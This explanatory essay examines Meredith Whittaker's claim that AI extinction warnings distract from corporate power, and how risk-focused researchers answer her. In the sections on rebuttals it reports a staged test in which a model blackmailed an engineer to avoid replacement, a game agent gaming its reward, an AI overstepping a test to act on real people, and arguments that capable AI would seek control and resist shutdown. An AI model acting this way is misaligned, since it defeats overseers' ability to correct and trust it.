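# Meredith Whittaker's argument that AI extinction talk distracts from corporate power

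## What did Whittaker say in 2023, and what was she answering?

Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). In spring 2023, prominent scientists and company heads were warning that AI might one day wipe out humanity. Whittaker argued that such warnings distracted from the companies that control the technology and from the damage it was already doing.

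The warnings concerned existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In this debate, the fear is mostly that people will lose control of very capable AI. Whittaker pointed to present harms, the damage that AI systems already do through biased decisions, surveillance, poor working conditions and pollution. The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk reduces the attention or action given to present harms and to corporate power. She has not dropped the argument. *Meredith Whittaker* (2026), an October profile by the Chilean news site El Mostrador, described her as questioning apocalyptic predictions about AI and warning about its negligent use.

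### From Google to Signal

Whittaker joined Google in 2006 and stayed for thirteen years. She told TIME that her doubts about AI began around 2013, when the company was reorganising itself around machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. She controlled a budget, and someone pitched her a system to predict future genocides. She asked how it would define a genocide, and what would happen if a system built on sloppy data swayed a decision. After reading further, she concluded that AI depended on quantities of data and computing power that only the richest technology companies had. In 2017 she and the researcher Kate Crawford founded AI Now at New York University.

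That same year she began organising inside Google against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. More than three thousand employees signed the protest letter she wrote, and Google did not renew the contract. In November 2018 she helped lead a walkout of about 20,000 staff over the company's handling of sexual harassment and its wider workplace policies (Fortune, 2019).

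Whittaker maintains that Google forced her out, while Google maintains that she chose to leave. In April 2019 she and Claire Stapleton, another walkout organiser, accused the company of retaliating against them, which Google denied. Whittaker wrote that Google had told her she could stay only if she would "abandon" her work on AI ethics and her role at AI Now, according to a summary published by the AI Now Institute. She left that July. The two accounts are closer than they sound, since an employer can lead someone to resign by taking away the work she cares about, and the main dispute is whether Google changed her job to punish her.

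GoogleWalkout published Whittaker's farewell note to colleagues in *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*. One passage, which the blog Boing Boing reproduced, contains the core of her later position: "The use of AI for social control and oppression is already emerging." She thought there was little time to build guardrails before AI became part of basic infrastructure. She was therefore concerned with present harms almost four years before the extinction warnings reached the front pages.

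From 2021 to 2022, Whittaker advised Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. She advised on the link between AI harms and concentration of power, where a few companies or people control AI and the decisions that depend on it. She became Signal's president in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The warnings of spring 2023

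OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than its predecessors, in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, was dated 22 March and reached the press a week later. It called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to expose synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

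Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at the launch. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, after advising the institute's staff on the text. The count eventually passed 31,000.

The letter covers more than extinction. It raises propaganda and the automation of jobs alongside loss of control of civilisation, and says decisions about these matters "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a position close to Whittaker's own. The first work in its footnotes is a paper on the dangers of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, the Future of Life Institute had to answer the charge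 that it did not care about present harms. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among harms that AI was already causing, and called present and future problems "not mutually exclusive".

Next, on 1 May, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after ten years so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, then 75, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. He took care not to attack Google, writing in a tweet carried by Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, that it "has acted very responsibly".

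Some of Hinton's worries were immediate: lost jobs, false information, and people using AI to do harm. The worry that made headlines was that machines would become more intelligent than people and take control. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reported the argument Hinton gave for this at a conference that week. Sooner or later, someone will give an AI system the ability to set its own subgoals, the intermediate aims that help it complete its task. Because more control over the world helps with almost any task, a capable system will tend to adopt getting control as a subgoal. It will also have learned from human writing how to manipulate people, so it can get them to act for it and need not be able to act physically itself.

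Hinton had no remedy to offer, and he had not signed the pause letter. He told CNN that if Americans stopped working on AI, people in China would continue (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*). Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, quoted him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic"; he wanted development to continue, with comparable resources devoted to making AI safe.

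On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. People found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the center kept the statement short to show how many experts shared that concern.

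More than 350 people signed the statement at first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. Unlike the pause letter, which called for AI companies to stop some of their work, the statement set a priority without specifying who should do what about it, so a chief executive could sign without changing any plans.

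Whittaker signed neither text. In a newspaper interview that June, she doubted the good faith of both, arguing that the people behind them could pause the work themselves. Her argument applies to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but not to Bengio or Russell, who ran no AI company and had asked the companies to stop.

### The Fast Company interview

Whittaker's fullest statement of the argument was a response to Hinton. It came earlier, in the week of his announcement and some weeks before the Statement on AI Risk. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she began by criticizing his conduct, calling his round of interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not helped when colleagues took risks.

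She meant Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both worked on AI ethics at Google. In late 2020, Google managers told Gebru to take the names of Google employees off the language-model paper. She set conditions and said she would consider resigning if the company refused them. Google says she resigned, but she says she was fired. Google dismissed Mitchell in 2021. Whittaker had not seen Hinton at the rallies against Maven either, or heard from him when, by her account, Google hired a union-busting firm. She reasoned that warnings from inside a company only work if the people who give them are safe, so a senior figure who keeps quiet while the company punishes them endorses the punishment.

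Mitchell was making the same complaint that week, Fortune (2023) reported. Hinton later explained that colleagues he trusted had disagreed about Gebru's case.

This bears more on whom the public listens to than on whether Hinton was right about AI, since he could have failed his colleagues and still understood the technology. Whittaker observed that the people who raised concrete concerns earliest were mostly women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, and that the press treated the matter as settled once "the father" had spoken. She made clear elsewhere that this was her grievance. Thalen quoted her tweet from those days in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*: "I'm not arguing w the fact that AI poses risks."

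The interviewer then raised Hinton's answer to a question about Gebru on CNN. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines outgrowing human intelligence and taking over. Whittaker called it "stunning" that anyone would deny that current harms were existential. She said they fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She took him to mean "Those aren't existential to me." In her view, a rich man with investments in AI start-ups could ignore discrimination, but a superintelligent machine would threaten his own place at the top.

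The two of them were using one word in two senses. Hinton meant a threat to the existence of humanity. Whittaker meant a threat to the existence of particular people, to their liberty, livelihood or life. In his sense a wrongful arrest after a false face match is not existential, and in hers it plainly can be. Both statements can be true together, which leaves a disagreement about what deserves attention first. Her guess at his motives does not settle that, and it sits awkwardly with his warning that everyone faces the same danger.

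The interviewer asked Whittaker whether people should worry that AI would "come to life" and wipe out humanity. She replied that she saw no evidence that large machine learning models had "the spark of consciousness". The models also depended on fragile physical things, she said, since people could unplug the servers, data centres could flood and the water for cooling could run out. She compared the fear to that of children who tell ghost stories until everyone in the room is frightened. She thought that a system that seems to listen and respond puts people into a kind of trance, and they start to believe someone is there.

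Much of this is about consciousness, which Hinton does not mention in his argument. A system could pursue control as a subgoal without experiencing anything. The point about unplugging servers does address Hinton's argument, though he meant his remarks on manipulation to cover that case.

The interviewer suggested that talk of AI extinction drew attention from threats like climate change or harms to marginalised people. Whittaker agreed that it distracted people from real problems, which she said were tougher than "war-game hypotheticals" about something mostly invented. She added that it distracted them in particular from the fact that these were "technologies controlled by a handful of corporations", which would decide what to build and whom it would serve. Her remedy was therefore for workers to organise and withhold their labour. Because the companies cannot run without them, she argued,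 workers can stop a project, as she believed they had shown at Google. She thought this more effective than leaving first and speaking out afterwards, as Hinton had done.

### Five claims

Whittaker's case is easier to test as five separate claims. She argued for some of them at length and mostly assumed the others.

1. The extinction scenario lacks evidence. In the interview she rested this on the absence of consciousness and on the physical fragility of data centres. She has held to the view about consciousness: Constantin (2026), in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*, reported her warning that chatbots are not sentient.
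2. Today's AI rests on surveillance data and on compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, and a few firms hold both. She traces their position to the surveillance business model, which earns money by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to target advertising or make predictions about them.
3. The harms of AI already fall on people with little power, such as the groups she listed in reply to Hinton's CNN remark.
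4. Extinction talk draws attention away from corporate control and present harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it concerns agenda-setting: influence over which problems the press, funders and lawmakers take up, as distinct from what individuals think about them.
5. This serves the companies. The Fast Company interview only hints at it. She came closer in June, a week after the Statement on AI Risk, when she told Context that the technology industry risked having too much influence over efforts to regulate AI. The usual name for that worry is regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by the industry it is meant to restrain, to that industry's benefit.

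Claims 2 and 3, on corporate control and present harms, could both be true even if claim 1, 4 or 5 is false. A few firms might own the data and the chips, and poor people might bear the harms, and AI might still escape those firms' control. Risk-focused researchers, who hold that existential risk from AI is serious enough to need action now, expect a race between a few rich companies to be one way this happens. Claim 4 would be false if alarm about extinction made lawmakers more willing to act on AI of every kind, even if the alarm were groundless. If the alarm drew attention away from present harms but led to strict limits on the largest developers, claim 4 would be true and claim 5 false.

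## What is the case that corporate power is the real danger?

The surveillance business model is older than the AI boom. Google, Facebook and others spent the 2000s building an online advertising industry on it. In Whittaker's view, they ended that decade owning nearly everything machine learning would later need.

### How advertising led to AI

The advertising companies built data centres to store and analyse their records of what users did. Because their search engines and social networks were free, more people used them and left more records. By the early 2010s, a few companies had data on the behaviour of billions of people, the computers to process it, and products through which they could quickly offer new features to those same people.

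Whittaker's essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) dates the turning point to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. She pointed out that the technique was decades old and worked so well because its builders could apply far more data and computing power to it. If results improve mainly with data and computing power, the companies with the most of both have the advantage. She argued that university researchers then came to depend on those companies for computing time, funding and jobs, which left fewer experts free to criticise them.

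AlexNet fits this story only partly. Hinton and two students built it at the University of Toronto with two gaming chips, and academics had assembled its roughly one million training images from the public web. Corporate money mattered more afterwards. Google bought the three researchers' start-up within months, and the cost of training the largest models soon exceeded university budgets.

In 2023, Whittaker told Slate that AI amounts to "statistical systems that make predictions", and that the companies she was discussing train these systems on data gathered through surveillance. She added that the same companies rent out the cloud computing that other institutions increasingly rely on. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces parts of the interview. In Context, she described the AI boom as part of a "surveillance derivative" business and said that a handful of companies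 had "arguably more power than many nation states".

The last step in her argument is about AI companies that never sold advertising. Training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as she told Axios in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024), so a start-up has to rent compute from a company that owns data centres. At *The Futurist Summit*, a Washington Post event in October 2023, she said that Microsoft and OpenAI "have to be understood as the same entity". She described ChatGPT as a very expensive advertisement for the access to OpenAI's models that Microsoft sells through Azure, its cloud service.

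### How well the evidence fits

Her argument is strongest on computing power. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. In mid-2025 Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 30% of the world cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These three companies have also put billions of dollars into the best-known AI start-ups, Microsoft into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google into Anthropic.

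Surveillance explains less of this than she suggests. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, but Microsoft makes most of its money from software and cloud services, and Nvidia, TSMC and ASML sell hardware. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Both have earned most of their revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models, although OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT.

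Language models also don't learn mainly from advertising profiles. The Context article that carried Whittaker's phrase also reported that tools like ChatGPT train on internet text, from Wikipedia entries and patent databases to forums for World of Warcraft players. Whittaker herself listed Reddit and 4chan among the sources at the Washington Post event. Records of which adverts people clicked do little to help a model write an essay, though they matter directly for other kinds of AI, such as the systems that rank posts or choose adverts. Using public writing without the writers' consent is a different grievance, even if someone could stretch "surveillance" to cover it, and copyright law bears on it more than privacy law does.

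Advertising helped language models mostly by paying for research and data centres. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, when advertising paid most of Google's bills. So a narrower version of claim 2 still holds, which is that a few companies control AI because they control compute, and surveillance profits paid for part of that compute.

Whittaker's description of OpenAI and Microsoft as "the same entity" was too strong. A few weeks after she said it, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman with almost no warning to Microsoft, which one division of a company could hardly do to another. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and he was back in charge of OpenAI within days. OpenAI has since agreed to rent computing from Oracle and Amazon as well. It can make its suppliers compete for its business, but there are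 only a few of them.

### Would open models loosen the grip?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the model. Supporters of these "open-weight" models expect them to spread power more widely. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Whittaker replied that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend such a model but still lack the data, labour and compute to build a competing one. A company that gives away a model or tool can also profit when outside developers improve it and get used to building on the company's technology.

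Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, adds that large companies keep their distribution networks and their power to set technical standards. She calls borrowing open-source software's good reputation "narrative arbitrage". She still sees uses for open models. They let a business keep confidential data on its own premises, and Signal uses a small one to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them.

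China is the hardest test of this position. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released an open-weight model that competed with the best American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and chip purchases. China has continued to produce strong open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own machines without OpenAI's permission, and no American company can raise the hospital's price or cut off its access. The leading firms have therefore lost more control than Whittaker allows.

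The hospital still cannot train the next model itself, so it depends on others continuing to publish models. Whittaker now describes "two poles of power in AI", the United States and China, which kept American platforms out and built its own. Alibaba, one of the main Chinese publishers of open models, is the kind of giant platform company she has in mind.

### Who already bears the harm

Whittaker pointed Context to Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini in support of claim 3, that AI already harms people with little power. Their study *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but the worst program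 was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.7% of the time. All three companies later released versions with much lower error rates, so publicity can force companies to fix such problems.

Errors by face-analysis software can hurt people directly when they occur in police searches rather than tests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Face recognition software had linked his driving-licence photograph to a poor security-camera image of a shoplifter in a shop, although Williams had not been there. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

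AI development also harms the workers who prepare its data. Context cited a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, that listed the abuse of data annotators in Kenya among the harms of AI. Billy Perrigo had investigated one such case for TIME in January 2023. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, read and labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. One man told Perrigo he had suffered recurring visions after reading one passage. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for their work.

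These three cases show that the harms are real and who bore them, but not how common they are. Corporate power also played a larger part in some than in others. In Nairobi, a well-funded laboratory and its contractor set the terms, much as Whittaker would predict. In Detroit, a much smaller contractor had supplied the software, the state owned the licence photographs, and police officers failed to check the result, so breaking up Google would not have prevented Williams's detention.

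In the Slate interview, Whittaker extended her reply to Hinton, arguing that waiting for a threat that reaches even "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harms to other people do not yet count. This is a fair complaint against anyone who proposes to wait, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to act on both current harms and the future threat.

### Her remedies

Because Whittaker thinks companies draw their power from data, she wants the law to limit what they may collect. She told Context that such privacy rules would deprive AI models of raw material. In the Fast Company interview, her remedy was organised labour, which can also resist the AI systems that other employers buy. She expects meaningful regulation to come from the demands of the people at risk, because they know the harms best and have the least influence over lawmakers. She has little faith in the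 US Congress, and noted at the Washington Post event that it had failed for about twenty years to pass a federal privacy law.

Her favourite example was the Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, which struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given was generated by it. Whittaker considered this the best AI regulation anyone had yet achieved. The contract dealt with a present harm without waiting for a legislature, but it did not change who owned AI. It also depended on a strong union in a rich industry, and Sama's annotators had nothing comparable.

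Data limits address surveillance better than they address language models, which can still learn from public text. They can also help the largest companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% within a week of the European Union's main privacy law taking effect in 2018. The market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated, because sites tended to drop the smaller ones. None of Whittaker's three remedies deals directly with compute, where the evidence of concentration is strongest. Competition law would come closer, and she had advised the agency that enforces it.

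She also offers Signal as a working alternative. She told Axios that Signal is a non-profit because a for-profit company would very likely face pressure to weaken its users' privacy.

### From chatbots to agents

At the Washington Post event, Whittaker said that generative AI, which produces text and images, was "not actually that useful". She compared it to Web3, a wave of investment in blockchain services that had already faded. That forecast was wrong. In *Open Source* she complains about influencers who win over chief executives with a prototype that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made in three minutes, but a tool that can do this has some use. The mistake does not weaken her larger argument, because control over a technology matters more if the technology works.

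Whittaker's warnings have moved to AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps on a user's behalf. TechCentral.ie's *Signal Technology Foundation head issues warning over AI agents* (2025) reported her example, from a talk, of an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and messages friends about it. The agent needs access to the user's browser, bank card, calendar and messaging app. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. An agent on one of those devices reads them after decryption, so the conversation can end up on an AI company's servers even if the encryption works perfectly. *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Whittaker considered this a danger to the survival of secure messaging apps. By June 2026 she was calling Microsoft's Copilot agents a backdoor, according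 to Constantin.

One possible answer is to run the AI on the user's own device. Whittaker says in *Open Source* that large language models are too big for that. Apple and Google already run small ones on phones, but the most capable still need a data centre. Local processing would not satisfy her anyway. Recall, a Microsoft feature, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and stores the text on the computer. *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that she objected at a Paris summit that anyone who hacked the machine would find it all there.

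Signal's response to Microsoft's Recall shows what Whittaker means by corporate control. In May 2025, Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots of its app on Windows 11. Microsoft had decided what Recall could capture and had given messaging apps no setting to block it, so Signal, with tens of millions of users, had to use a feature designed to stop people from copying films. The surveillance argument is stronger for AI agents than it was in 2023, because an agent needs a person's private messages to manage their affairs, while a language model can learn to write without them.

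### The BBC interview and the Chinese ship

In October 2026, weeks after leading AI executives had called for a slowdown, Whittaker told the BBC that the fear of AI turning on humanity has no scientific basis (Mohan, 2026, *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*). She thought AI did pose a real risk, through reckless use. She cited a CNN story about a chatbot that gave American intelligence false information about a Chinese ship, and said the United States had almost gone to war with China.

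Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported for CNN that an AI error nearly led the US military to intercept a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military looking like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

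CNN relied on four unnamed people, two of whom described the preparations to board. One of them said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN's reporting therefore supports the claims that the report was false and that a boarding nearly happened. How China would have responded to a boarding is guesswork, and Whittaker stated one source's judgement as fact.

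The episode is good evidence of reckless use. Schuler notes that military units were using different AI systems under different safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the systems' output. The episode is weaker evidence about corporate power, because the recklessness was the military's own. Whittaker also told the BBC that a system capable of such an error cannot be superintelligent by any measure. That is true of the chatbot the analyst used, but people who fear losing control of AI mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet.

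## How do researchers who fear extinction answer her?

Few risk-focused researchers have answered Whittaker by name. They have mostly replied to the distraction argument in general or to other people who make it. Their answer to claim 1, that the extinction scenario lacks evidence, rests on an argument that predates ChatGPT and does not involve machines coming to life.

### A danger that needs no consciousness

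Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay the argument out in roughly five steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat.
2. Some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. A system that has stopped running cannot finish its task, so it has a reason to keep running, and more resources nearly always help.
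3. An AI system that can improve AI might improve itself, and get better at improving itself each time, until it far surpasses people.
4. When people see that the system is not doing what they meant, they will try to shut it down or change its goal. The system then has a reason to resist.
5. A system that plans and persuades much better than people do would probably win that contest.

Hinton's argument about subgoals is a version of the second step. Having a "goal" here means only picking actions that lead to some result. A chess program can protect its king without fearing checkmate. Hinton has said in other interviews that chatbots may already have some kind of subjective experience, but his argument does not depend on this.

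Whittaker's objection is stronger if "consciousness" is read loosely to mean having goals. The chatbots of early 2023 mostly wrote a reply and then did nothing until the next question, so it was fair to ask where a lasting goal would come from. AI agents have weakened that objection because they work towards goals that users set.

Swoboda and colleagues also describe a second route to extinction, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Neither of Whittaker's 2023 objections applies to it, because the AI would not need aims of its own and people could still release the weapon after the AI was switched off. This route is closer to the reckless use that she does count as a real risk.

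### Why people might not be able to pull the plug

A trained model is a large file that people can copy. Companies run the same model in many data centres at once, so a flood in one would have little effect on its availability. Nobody could find and delete every copy of the open-weight model that DeepSeek released in 2025. However, the most capable models still need racks of specialised chips, so a stray copy would need access to them to run. The concentration of compute that Whittaker objects to would make such a model easier to shut down, since a few companies could switch off much of the world's computing capacity.

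People might not want to turn off an AI system that hospitals, banks and governments had come to rely on. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. That was an accident involving ordinary software, but it gives some idea of the disruption a deliberate shutdown would cause. Whittaker makes a similar point when she warns that other institutions depend on a few companies' clouds.

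The system might also resist being shut down. Hinton said in a talk, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, that AI systems had already tried to blackmail engineers to prevent this. Anthropic had reported such a case in May 2025. Its staff had Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The result shows that a model can choose to resist, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use or whether it would succeed.

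Engineers have also seen small versions of the first step many times. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

The fifth step still rests on argument alone, because nobody has built a system that outclasses people in the way it requires. Whittaker's remark about fragile data centres counts somewhat against it. People supply the electricity, the cooling water and the chips, so a machine that killed them soon would lose what it needs to run. Risk-focused researchers answer that it could wait until robots did this work, or persuade people to keep doing it. That is plausible, but it adds stages at which people could notice what was happening.

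### What the record of 2026 adds

Models have improved a great deal since the Fast Company interview. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the abilities of public models that matter most for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test, though without causing real-world harm. The incident was far from an attempt to take control, but it counts against Whittaker's reason for dismissing the danger, because people could see that the model had overstepped without settling whether it was conscious.

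The third step, AI speeding up AI, was speculation when the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. METR has now measured something like its early stages. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. The team reviewed data on compute, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

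The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The public therefore has to take the strongest part of the case on trust from a company with a stake in the answer and an evaluator that could not publish everything it saw.

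Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a far larger change in how fast researchers work. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows as before, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up between four and nine times. Cotra rounds this up to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She calls the figure very uncertain, though staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If the acceleration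 kept compounding, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long warned of extinction, draws a stronger conclusion from the same findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that progress this fast would probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that the companies could stop. METR's measurements are evidence only about the speed of progress. His prediction of extinction rests on the older argument about AI's goals and resistance, which faster progress makes more urgent but no better supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low.

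Whittaker's statement to the BBC that the fear has no scientific basis is too strong. Researchers have observed systems that pursue the wrong target, models that resist replacement in staged tests, and AI that speeds up its own development. Nobody has observed these combining into a loss of control, let alone extinction, and nobody can safely test whether they would. We would therefore expect to lack direct evidence whether or not the danger is real. The same is true of many invented dangers, so the case for this one depends on how well each step of the argument is supported.

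### Do the two concerns have to compete?

People who study AI's present harms and those who study loss of control have often disliked each other, though their leading figures are less divided on substance. In an essay on the two fields, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson telling an audience in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other".

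In August 2023 Rolling Stone asked Hinton whether he stood by his CNN remark about Gebru. He still thought that machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence was the more serious threat. But he added, in the version Rolling Stone India published, that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He conceded more than he had on CNN but kept the ranking that had angered Whittaker. He has since spoken publicly about nearer problems too. In November 2025 he joined Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University to warn about job losses and autonomous weapons, as NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers* reported.

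Bengio never ranked short-term and long-term dangers so sharply. In the week of Hinton's announcement, he told the Associated Press that both were "very serious", in an interview that Fortune carried. He had warned for years about biased data, automated weapons and disruption to jobs. That week he worried most that people would use chatbots to spread disinformation, launch cyber attacks and destabilise democracies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which he later chaired, is better evidence of his priorities than a sentence in an interview, because it covers bias, privacy and market concentration as well as loss of control.

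The fullest reply came from Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two researchers who had helped draft the Statement on AI Risk and collect signatures for it. In their 2023 Time essay, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they answered the distraction argument without mentioning Whittaker. They called the choice between present and future harms a "false dichotomy" because both have the same causes.

One cause is that engineers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Their example is software that an American health system used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used past spending as a stand-in for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software rated them as healthier than they were. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the error would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Nobody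 had asked for discrimination, but the software's target differed from what people wanted. Whittaker had spotted a similar problem in the genocide-prediction pitch at Google.

The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Brauner and Chan point to Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened users. They also cite the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles to cut costs and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. They expect the same pressures to make organisations hand over more and more decisions to AI before anyone knows how to control it.

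The Dutch case fits Brauner and Chan's argument less well than the hospital case. Dutch law at the time could make a family repay a whole year's childcare benefit over a small error, and officials enforced it harshly, so software that did exactly what they wanted could still have ruined people. Better technical control helps whoever holds it, and making a surveillance system more reliable makes it better at surveillance. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms and work on extinction sometimes differ. Much of the difference is that technical control doesn't prevent harm when the people using a system want it to do something harmful.

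Researchers who fear extinction agree with Whittaker more on remedies than on the diagnosis. They propose democratic oversight of compute and data, independent audits of AI companies, human control of critical decisions, and more public money for research outside the industry. The compute proposal addresses the part of corporate power that her remedies do not. If governments monitored who uses large amounts of compute, and for what, they would know far more about the leading companies, although those companies would still own the chips.

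### Concentrated power as a catastrophe

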